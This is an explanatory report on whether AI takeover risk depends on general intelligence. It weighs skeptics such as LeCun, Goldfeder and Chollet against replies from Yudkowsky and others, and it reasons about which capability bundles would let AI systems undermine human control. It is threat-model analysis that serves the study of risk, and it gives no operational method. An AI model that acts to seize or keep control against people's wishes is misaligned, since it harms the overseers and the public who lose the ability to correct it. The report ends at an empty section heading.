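# Does AI takeover risk depend on general intelligence? The skeptical argument and its replies

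## What is the argument that there can be no AI takeover without general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of mental tasks that people can. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes, and some researchers think AGI could bring one about. Skeptics often answer that AGI makes no sense as an idea or that it is far in the future, and many of their readers conclude that they can stop worrying about a takeover. That conclusion depends on what this report calls the generality premise, the assumption that a takeover would require general intelligence. People on both sides tend to leave this assumption unstated.

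### What "general intelligence" means

In the late 1990s AI researchers were succeeding at single tasks, most famously with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some of their colleagues thought the field had lost sight of its old goal, a broadly capable machine. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to their frustration. The computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg put the name into circulation in 2002, according to the essay *agi (disambiguation)*. Goertzel meant a system with some self-understanding and self-control that solves varied problems in varied settings and learns to solve new ones. Few later definitions keep all of these requirements.

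Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, classify the definitions now in use by whether a system must do tasks straight away or learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. They find three clusters, which correspond roughly to what a system can do, what it can learn, and what paid work it can replace.

Definitions of AGI based on what a system can do usually use a person as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from human psychological testing, which divides ability into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. It deliberately leaves out physical skill and economic value. In their "Levels of AGI" proposal, researchers at Google DeepMind instead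 grade how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it covers. Their levels range from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and they think most people who say "AGI" mean the second level, "Competent".

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for, and he tests it with visual puzzles that people find easy and that a machine cannot pass by memorizing. By this definition, a system might know all of medicine and still be rather unintelligent. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a far stronger standard, universal intelligence, which is the ability to achieve goals across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. No person comes close to that, and Legg and Hutter did not claim otherwise.

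Companies and forecasters favor economic definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed an employment test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Surveys of experts often use a similar concept, "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profits.

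Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which of these definitions is used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against each kind of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed only where the definition let the claimant choose the tasks. It failed under the psychological test battery, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, because the systems were strong on knowledge but very weak on long-term memory. It also failed under Chollet's definition, and there was too little evidence about replaced labor to decide under the economic definition. Newer systems would no doubt score differently, but the same evidence could still support different answers under different definitions.

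Forecasts for AGI also depend on how it is defined. In a survey of experts that Aguilera Briones cites, now a few years old, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Full automation of labor sounds like nearly the same thing, but the experts put the date for even odds of it at 2116. So anyone who calls AGI impossible or remote should say which definition they are using.

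### Takeover, loss of control and misalignment

Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report already calls today's chatbots "general-purpose", so this definition does not assume AGI. Some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction, while others find all loss-of-control scenarios implausible.

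Other official definitions are looser. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively hand over control as well as those where AI systems actively undermine it. People could lose control passively by relying too much on quite limited software. The definitions in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) are looser still. Under them, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and the potential for this has existed for a long time.

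That breadth makes the generality premise easy to refute if "loss of control" is substituted for "takeover". A company that can no longer correct its own scheduling software has lost some control, and this can happen without AGI. The interesting question is whether systems without general intelligence could take control of human affairs and keep it.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain how it differs from loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay under their control. A misaligned system might also stay under control if its safeguards are good enough, though researchers dispute how long safeguards would hold against very capable systems.

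The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control. Systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy the systems where they have, or can get, the opportunity to do so. The generality premise concerns only the first condition. Someone could reject it and still think a takeover very unlikely, because they expect well-behaved systems or careful deployment.

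### The argument, step by step

Put as plainly as possible, the argument runs:

(1) An AI takeover would require general intelligence.

(2a) General intelligence is an incoherent idea, so no machine could have it; or

(2b) general intelligence is a coherent idea, but machines are a long way from having it.

(3) So an AI takeover is impossible, if 2a is right, or is not a present concern, if 2b is right.

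The two versions support very different conclusions. If nothing could ever count as generally intelligent, and a takeover would require something that did, then a takeover will never happen, however much AI progresses. The distance version supports only the conclusion that a takeover can't happen yet. That conclusion holds for a limited time, so anyone who relies on it has to keep checking whether the distance has shrunk.

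People easily confuse the two, partly because "incoherent" covers two complaints. One is that nobody agrees on what the word means. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning." The other is that nothing could fit the description. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Only the second complaint supports "never", because a thing can exist while people disagree about what to call it, as Pluto did while astronomers argued for years about what counts as a planet.

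The argument is valid only if "general intelligence" means the same thing in both steps, so it can't use a modest meaning in step 1 and an extravagant one in step 2. A stronger definition makes it easier to show that no machine will meet it, but harder to believe that a takeover would require it. For example, universal intelligence is probably out of reach for any physical system, but no human conqueror had it either. If "general" means only "good at a fair number of different things", step 1 becomes quite plausible, but step 2 becomes hard to defend.

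The distance version also has to assume that a distant danger does not call for attention now. That may be true of some dangers, but it does not follow from distance alone.

### Where a reply can enter

One can deny step 1 and say that a takeover would require a certain combination of abilities, whether or not that combination counts as "general". This reply has the unusual advantage of not requiring the skeptic to give up any claim about AGI. One can agree that the term is muddled, that human minds are specialized and that no machine will ever match them across the board, and still think the danger is real. A reader commenting at the online magazine Persuasion gave the example of a calculator wired to a gun and set to fire when the answer is 13. It will shoot whoever types 6+7, however stupid it is otherwise. The example shows that narrow machines can kill, but it falls far short of showing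 that they can take over, and a serious version of the reply has to say which abilities would be enough.

One can deny step 2. A defender has to answer the charge of incoherence with a sensible definition of AGI that a machine could meet, and the charge of distance by showing that machines are close to AGI or have already reached it. Some academics do say machines have reached it, as Goldfeder and colleagues note with some exasperation. This reply keeps the debate about danger centered on the meaning of AGI, a dispute in which no side has had much success so far.

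One can also accept both steps but dispute what follows about timing. This works only against the distance version, since preparing for something impossible would be pointless. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replies to the claim that dangerous AI is too far off by noting that safety methods may take even longer to develop. Skeptics have a decent answer in the computer scientist Michael Littman's comparison of such early safety work to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who reproduce his remarks in *AI Risk Skepticism*, object that AI systems are already in use, so engineers have something to work on. That leaves open Littman's question of whether lessons from those systems would carry over to AGI.

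### Who actually makes this argument?

Hardly anyone makes the full argument, though the doubts behind it are old. In 2009, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall skepticism about a runaway "intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy later sorted the objections to AI risk into six categories. He put "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" under priorities, and "Superintelligence is Impossible" under technical objections. (Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.) The claim that humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs, appears only in a list of objections for future analysis. By 2021, then, the ideas needed for step 2 had appeared as separate objections, but step 1 had no entry of its own.

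The longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy is organized in much the same way. It opens with the view that dangerous AI is too far off to matter, then turns to the view that we need not worry because we do not understand intelligence, and discusses claims of impossibility elsewhere. Both surveys are useful histories of the debate but not impartial assessments of it. They say on nearly every page that the skeptics are wrong, and they describe some of them as denialists, by analogy with people who reject climate science.

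Philosophers have taken up the subject more recently. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three arguments from the popular media: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human frailty, and that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it could stop a dangerous machine. None of these is the argument from general intelligence, and the checkpoints argument even grants, for the sake of discussion, that AGI and superintelligence are coherent and might one day exist. But their method also suits the argument from general intelligence. They state the best version of an argument already in circulation, with numbered premises, and do not attribute all of it to any person whose remarks suggested it.

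The same caution applies here, because most of the published pieces don't go as far as arguing that takeover is impossible without general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize the concept of AGI at length and note that it is central to the views of both pessimists and optimists about AI, but they draw no conclusion about takeover. Hanna and Bender criticize the companies and investors who profit from the term. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, denies that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, but this doesn't rule out a later date. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport answers fears of extinction by saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are not able to create superintelligent AI, which leaves open what anyone else might build later.

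The closest example of the complete inference is probably Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a call for an international ban, published under the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." It is about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than AGI, so even this example fits only loosely. One commenter, who reviews books about AI, argued less carefully that intelligence is hard to measure on a single scale and that warnings about machines surpassing ours therefore carry little weight. This is the incoherence version of the argument, with step 1 assumed but not stated. The same commenter still wanted guardrails on AI for other reasons.

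Step 1 is sometimes stated explicitly. In the discussion under *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues against AI doom, one participant held that an agent would have to be close to the best in all the relevant areas to conquer the world. Because no human meets that standard, the participant thought such an agent was very unlikely. Another participant accepted the requirement but disagreed with the conclusion, arguing that a general-purpose AI would tend to improve in all those areas together.

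The person arguing for the danger in that exchange conceded step 1, which is typical. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* concedes it too, despite its title. It warns that many people tune out because AGI is ill-defined or feels remote, and it argues that narrow systems could help someone make a bioweapon or mount cyberattacks at scale. But it lists loss of control among the risks that "do rely on the existence of AGI". Swoboda and colleagues say that the scenario of AI pursuing its own goals "typically assumes" AGI or superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who is plainly worried, locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which Uuk and colleagues report he calls the "AGI danger zone". When the people raising the alarm describe the threat this way, readers understandably take an argument against AGI as an argument against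 the threat.

A few names will recur. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, denies that even human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a persistent critic of the AI companies' claims. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology" and doubt that ability leads to power as easily as the pessimists suppose. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues for takeover risk in terms of advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, without using the word "general".

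## If "general intelligence" makes no sense as a concept, does the risk disappear?

The risk does not disappear. The best arguments against general intelligence rule out an ability so strong that no takeover would need it. LeCun, who makes these arguments most forcefully, expects machines to eventually match people in every domain. The arguments are still worth examining in full, partly because they expose some sloppiness in how people talk about the danger.

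### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues make the fullest version of the case. People tend to call a machine "general" when it can do what a human can, which assumes that humans are general. The four co-authors think humans are specialists, fitted by evolution for the tasks survival depended on and hopeless at most others. We don't notice because we can't perceive our blind spots. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round.

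The skeptics reject as circular the defenses that an ordinary educated adult can do many things and that humanity can train somebody for any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Both defenses measure range by the tasks humans happen to do. The skeptics' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever. He shows how far humans can adapt to chess, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

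In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun argues that if we had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. This is true, but it leaves out that the person who buys the gadget can also use it. The forum essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly argues that humans with computers, and humans in organizations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, though they still have blind spots.

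Goldfeder and colleagues then go through the popular definitions of AGI. They require a useful definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they find a fault in every one.

| Definition of AGI | Fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues) | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general, and the standard is too narrow |
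| Can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can (Hassabis) | Inconsistent | It covers only human tasks, and seems to leave out physical ones |
| Acquires new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Inconsistent | Chollet himself grants that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense |
| Performs a wide range of tasks at human level or above ("Levels of AGI") | Infeasible | Finite resources don't allow direct performance on that scale |
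| Achieves goals in all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Infeasible | Finite resources again |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Unassessable | The set of tasks to test keeps growing |

Only the charge of infeasibility could support the word "never". The definitions called "inconsistent" describe things that can plainly exist. One standard is the abilities of a well-educated adult, which such adults already have. If a goal can't be assessed, progress toward it is hard to measure, but a machine could still reach it even if no one could say exactly when.

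The verdict of infeasibility is convincing for Legg and Hutter's definition but looks hasty for the one in "Levels of AGI", because a wide range of tasks is much less than all tasks.

The paper anticipates the objection that all this is semantics. It argues that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal, and that the belief that human intelligence is general has led people to aim at imitating humans, which is far too modest a goal. This is a reasonable argument about where research should go, but it gives no reason to think the resulting machines would be safe.

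### Hassabis's objection and LeCun's count

The dispute became public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, and Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. By a general system, Hassabis meant one whose architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models are roughly of this kind. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. He also found it amazing that creatures evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

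LeCun's most striking argument on the other side, also from that December, is a count. It runs as follows.

1. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibers. Suppose that each is either on or off at a given moment. A glimpse of the world is then a string of a million bits, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible glimpses.
2. A simple visual task, such as deciding whether there is a cat in view, assigns a yes or a no to every possible glimpse. Each glimpse can go either way, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks.
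3. A brain has roughly 10^14 connections between neurons. At 32 bits for each connection, a complete description takes 3.2×10^15 bits. That allows at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different brains, and so at most that many tasks that some brain could represent.
4. The second number is a vanishingly small fraction of the first.

LeCun had been making a version of this argument for years. In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an older interview, he gives the number of tasks as 2^1,000,000. That is the number of glimpses, so he was understating his case enormously. He also describes a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibers in a random order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex has mostly local connections and relies on neighboring points in the world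 arriving at neighboring places in the brain. "So we are ridiculously specialized," he concludes. The interviewer wasn't entirely persuaded and said that the brain still seems impressively adaptable.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical computer as well as to the brain. A machine with *n* bits of storage, counting its program, can be in at most 2^*n* states, so it can represent at most 2^*n* tasks. It would need 2^1,000,000 bits to have a state for every task in LeCun's count. That number has 301,030 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Even 52 on-off inputs give more possible tasks than LeCun's bound allows a brain to represent, because having a state for each task takes 2^52 bits, or about 4.5×10^15.

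A machine that could do every human job and had a million times the storage of a brain could represent at most 2^(3.2×10^21) tasks, which is still practically none of all possible tasks. A thermostat, a person and this machine would all score about zero by this measure, so it can't be used to determine which of them is dangerous.

Nearly all of the missing tasks have no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to write out the answer for every glimpse. There are far fewer short descriptions than tasks, so fewer than one task in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its full table of answers. LeCun knows this, and in the AI Podcast interview he compares these tasks to heat, physicists' name for the molecular motions we don't keep track of. He adds that those motions might have strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive. If so, a machine that could perceive it would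 have an advantage over us, which is no reason to worry less about takeover.

In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis at more length. They deny confusing two kinds of intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They doubt that brains can compute everything that is computable, even in principle. If brains could, they argue, it would still not matter much, because with finite memory, time and attention people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems."

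They have found a real weakness in Hassabis's position. His standard is too easy to meet, just as LeCun's is too hard. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop could also compute anything computable, and so run any learning procedure, but with a bad learning program it might need longer than the age of the universe to learn to tie a shoe. People want to know which of the problems that come up a machine can solve in the time available, and neither standard addresses that.

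The two men largely agree on the facts. Both accept that finite systems specialize and that people can learn many things evolution never prepared them for. LeCun told Manyika that his disagreement was with "the word *general*."

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The other mathematical support for the incoherence case, the No Free Lunch theorem, entered this debate in 2017 through Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at problem solving would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until AI far surpassed human intelligence. He claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the theorem.

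David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known form of the theorem in 1997. Take a finite set of possible inputs and a finite set of possible values, and let F be the set of all functions from the one to the other. A search method tries inputs one after another, never the same one twice, and observes the value of each. Then for any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of steps *m* and any sequence of observed values *d*,

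Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every function *f* in F. In words, if every possible function counts equally, the two methods are equally likely to come across any given run of values. No score based on those values can favor either method on average, even if one of them is a brilliant piece of engineering and the other picks inputs at random.

Wolpert had earlier proved a similar result for learning from examples, and a small case shows why it holds. Three yes-or-no inputs can combine in eight ways. Suppose a learner has seen the right answer for seven of these combinations and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two functions fit those seven answers, one that gives yes for the eighth and one that gives no. Any guess is right for one function and wrong for the other, so averaged over all functions, every learner is right half the time.

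All of this depends on counting every function equally. Goldfeder and colleagues summarize the theorem as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem, which does follow from it. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun takes the theorem to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, which is closer to his own count. Both summaries leave out the equal weighting, which matters most here. If every function were equally likely, the past would be no guide to the future, and nobody could learn anything.

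Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, illustrated this with coin flips in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A predictor that treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely will still give even odds on the next flip after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads and then a tail is as likely under that assumption as a thousand and one heads.

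By comparison, Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives a coin's next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads after *M* heads and *N* tails. That probability is one half before any flips, about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, and 1001/1002 after a thousand straight heads. The rule assumes no particular bias at the start, but its estimates soon reflect whatever bias the coin has. If the coin is fair, the estimate settles close to one half, and allowing for a bias makes the predictions only slightly less accurate.

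Yudkowsky then ranks several predictors by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would learn only that a third of the flips are heads. The most general is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that could learn any sequence a short program can generate, but that no real computer could carry out. None of these predictors beats the others when averaged over all possible sequences, but each is more general than the one before in a world that contains patterns.

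The theorem shows that a learner must assume something about its problems before it can do better than chance. But the assumption can be as broad as "simple patterns tend to continue", which is enough to start learning about physics, software and human behavior, the kinds of thing an AI would have to understand to take over. One participant in a forum discussion of Chollet's essay *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* argued that a superintelligent machine is one that outperforms humans in this universe, so its helplessness in a universe of pure randomness is irrelevant.

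Chollet also argued from observation that every intelligent system we know is highly specialized. Octopuses are specialized in being octopuses and humans in being human, he wrote, and a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky answered that the human problem is much more general than the octopus problem, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't." He also expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. Yudkowsky seems right, because specialization comes in degrees, and showing that humans are somewhat specialized doesn't show that they are as specialized as octopuses.

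The rest of Chollet's essay does not depend on the theorem. In a summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck on our intelligence, and that most of that intelligence resides in our civilization. Those claims concern how quickly a machine could improve and how much it could achieve alone, and they might be true even if general intelligence were a coherent concept. Yudkowsky said that he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not trying to show that an intelligence explosion would happen.

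### Does being good at one thing make a system worse at another?

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument for specialization that doesn't rely on impossible tasks. Given a fixed amount of energy, they write, a system that spends it on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many. They present this as a restatement of the No Free Lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem applies even to a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument is strongest if each task needs its own share of the energy, but often learning one thing helps with many tasks, as arithmetic does with both bookkeeping and carpentry.

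They grant that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. But when tasks compete for space in the model or push its settings in opposite directions, learning one can make the system worse at another, which is called "negative transfer". They attribute AlphaFold's dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes to its designers building and training it for that problem alone. They predict that a system that also had to fold laundry would not match a specialist at either task.

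This is probably good engineering advice, but the combined system could still match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each question to a part of the network that handles that kind of question. Many large models already work this way. The paper also recommends connecting separate specialists into larger systems where a job calls for it. The worry about takeover concerns the capability bundle, meaning the set of abilities that one system, or several working together, would have at the same time. It therefore makes little difference whether one network both plans and hacks or two networks in the same system divide the work.

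To judge the risk, we should also compare a broad model with people rather than with a specialist model. It might be worse at protein folding than AlphaFold and still be much better than any person. LeCun tells Manyika that the protein models that work well are "really specialized", but he also praises pretraining, in which engineers train a generic model on lots of data and then adapt it to a particular problem for which they have little. Pretraining would be no use if tasks had nothing in common.

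Some skeptics conclude from these trade-offs that the danger is small. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, welcomes "serious arguments that the risk of superintelligent AI has been overblown". The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* objects that the trade-offs that constrain evolved minds need not constrain artificial ones. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, while a data center's limits are far looser.

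The paper makes one more technical argument, which is closer to the real world than the others. Computer scientists have shown that even quite simple kinds of planning are intractable in the worst case, meaning that the computation needed grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Planning under uncertainty is about as hard. An AI trying to take over might actually face problems of this kind, unlike the patternless tasks in LeCun's count.

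Even so, the results limit everyone, including the people trying to stop the machine. A takeover is a contest, and winning it requires planning better than the other side, not planning perfectly. Computers beat Carlsen at chess even though they can't search through every possible game. The paper says that planning is possible in practice, and concludes only that there is no reason to expect planning across arbitrary environments to take little computation.

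*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that generalizing may be very hard. This is more careful than saying it is impossible, and it might be true. But it belongs to the distance version of the skeptical argument, and it would need evidence about how quickly machines are becoming more versatile.

### Larger-than-human machines

Also in 2017, a group of researchers parodied these arguments in "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes the passage most relevant to definitions. The passage argues that nobody can say what "human-level largeness" is, because it might mean height, volume or weight, and humans vary in all three. It adds that there are infinitely many ways to measure size, so any future machine will surely be larger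 than humans by some measures and smaller by others.

The parody works because cranes are obviously larger than people, so any form of argument that implies otherwise must be flawed. A concept can have several dimensions and no agreed threshold and still have clear cases at the far end. The parody has less force against the No Free Lunch theorem, which is a proof rather than a complaint about vagueness. The equivalent claim about size is that no machine can be larger than every possible object. That is true, but a machine doesn't need to be that large to endanger people.

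The comparison is limited because we know what a very large object can do to a person, since the physics is simple, but it is less clear how much a very capable AI could do to a civilization. Someone who agrees with the newsletter's description of the parody as "devastating" might still doubt that ability leads to power.

The same post began as a defense of the idea that human intelligence, from village idiot to genius, occupies a narrow band on a long scale, and that AI might pass through that band very quickly. Readers objected that there is no such scale, and the author partly agreed, calling the scale a simplification. A commenter went further and predicted that however skilled AI systems become, they will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, and that a system attempting something really big will run into trouble with tasks it is bad at. The commenter thought the risk would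 remain but look weirder than most depictions of it.

The incoherence case is strongest against the assumption that one ability implies another. If intelligence is not a single quantity, nobody can infer from a machine's test scores that it would also be good at deceiving people or running a power grid. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that an excellent result on something like an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities, and that strange mistakes on easy tasks don't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An argument for takeover that rests only on "it will be smarter than us", without specifying at which tasks, is therefore incomplete.

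### From "no general intelligence" to "no takeover"

Goldfeder and colleagues draw no conclusion about takeover, but others might try to draw one from their paper.

In place of AGI, they propose a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They leave open what counts as "useful" and don't insist on any one design, though they favor systems that learn from unlabeled data and build an internal model of how the world works.

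The tasks humans can do include persuading voters, breaking into computer networks, running companies, planning wars and designing better AI. An SAI could learn to beat us at any of them. Accepting everything in the paper therefore still leaves reason to worry, because its second half recommends building something at least as alarming as most versions of AGI.

A skeptic could reply that an SAI might never have all the abilities needed for a takeover at once. The definition requires that it could adapt to any human task, but the paper explicitly says it need not master the whole human range. It might have to be retrained for each job and lose some old skills as it gained new ones. That may be true of particular machines, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. Several copies could each adapt to a different task and then work together. And since an SAI is judged by how fast it learns, a better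 one would need less time to pick up whatever skills it lacked.

LeCun himself told Manyika he had no doubt that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans "in all domains, including science". The discussion thread *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes a stronger statement, that they will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One participant found this odd coming from someone who says there is no such thing as AGI, since such a machine would meet most people's definition of it. Another said the sensible version of his view is a complaint about terminology only, and not a crazy one. LeCun dismisses fears of superintelligent AI on other grounds, arguing that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

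The inference fails because the word "general" changes meaning between steps. The count and the theorem make step 2a true only if "general" means able to handle all possible problems, including patternless ones. No takeover would require that ability. If "general" means roughly as versatile as a capable person, step 2a is false, because capable people exist and nothing in the mathematics prevents a machine from matching them.

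An intermediate meaning of "general intelligence" would make both steps true only if it were demanding enough that no machine could meet it, yet modest enough that a takeover would require it. The two mathematical arguments can't supply such a meaning, because they rely on patternless problems to show impossibility, and a takeover involves none of those. The trade-offs between tasks do apply to realistic problems, but they show only that versatility has drawbacks, not that it is impossible.

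The paper's first claim, that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, also makes it harder to use the paper as an argument against the risk. Humans already dominate every other species on Earth, so if their intelligence is specialized, taking control of the planet can't require general intelligence. The paper comes close to stating this when it argues from the usefulness of humans that AI "does not need to be general to still be groundbreaking and powerful."

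## If machines still lack basic human abilities, is the danger far off?

Skeptics who make the distance version of the argument accept that a machine could have general intelligence one day but think today's machines are nowhere near it. They usually point to things machines can't do. Several of these gaps are real, and some are large. Whether they make a takeover remote depends on whether a takeover would require the missing abilities and how quickly machines are gaining them.

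### The case for distance in 2026

In July 2026 LeCun said that no robot matches a house cat. A cat can't do arithmetic, but it can cross an unfamiliar room, judge a jump and recover if it slips. He had made a similar point at Davos in January, as Kahn reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). LeCun said there that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can pass the bar exam and write code but can't deal with the physical world. He thinks this is why we have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

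LeCun's explanation is that these systems have no "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next and connects causes with effects. A system that can't foresee the results of its actions can't plan them. He doesn't expect more training on text to produce a world model, and in late 2025 he left Meta and founded AMI Labs to try to build world models from video.

In Seoul in October, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. A report by 박 (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, gives his reasons. He said that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. He also expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so he does not expect a superhuman machine to suddenly appear and rule over us.

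Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, rejects Geoffrey Hinton's whole account of how superintelligence will arrive. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, is perhaps the most famous scientist to warn about AI. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), Jordan summarizes Hinton's reasoning roughly as follows.

1. We have figured out how the brain works.
2. So we can reproduce it in silicon.
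3. We can then copy it as many times as we want.
4. By combining what all the copies learn, we would get a kind of exponential growth, and so superintelligence.

"None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan says, though he does not go through them one by one. He has good reason to doubt the first, since neuroscientists are still far from a full account of the brain, but engineers built today's systems without one. Copying a trained model is easy because it is a file of numbers, and companies already run many copies at once. Combining what the copies learn is harder, and nobody has shown that it would lead to exponential growth.

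So Jordan has good reasons to doubt Hinton's route, but other routes may exist, and a takeover might not require superintelligence. Much of the interview is about the motives of the people raising the alarm, which are weak evidence about what machines can do. Jordan also blames this year's incidents with AI agents on bad engineering, but that is a separate question from how capable the agents are.

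### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

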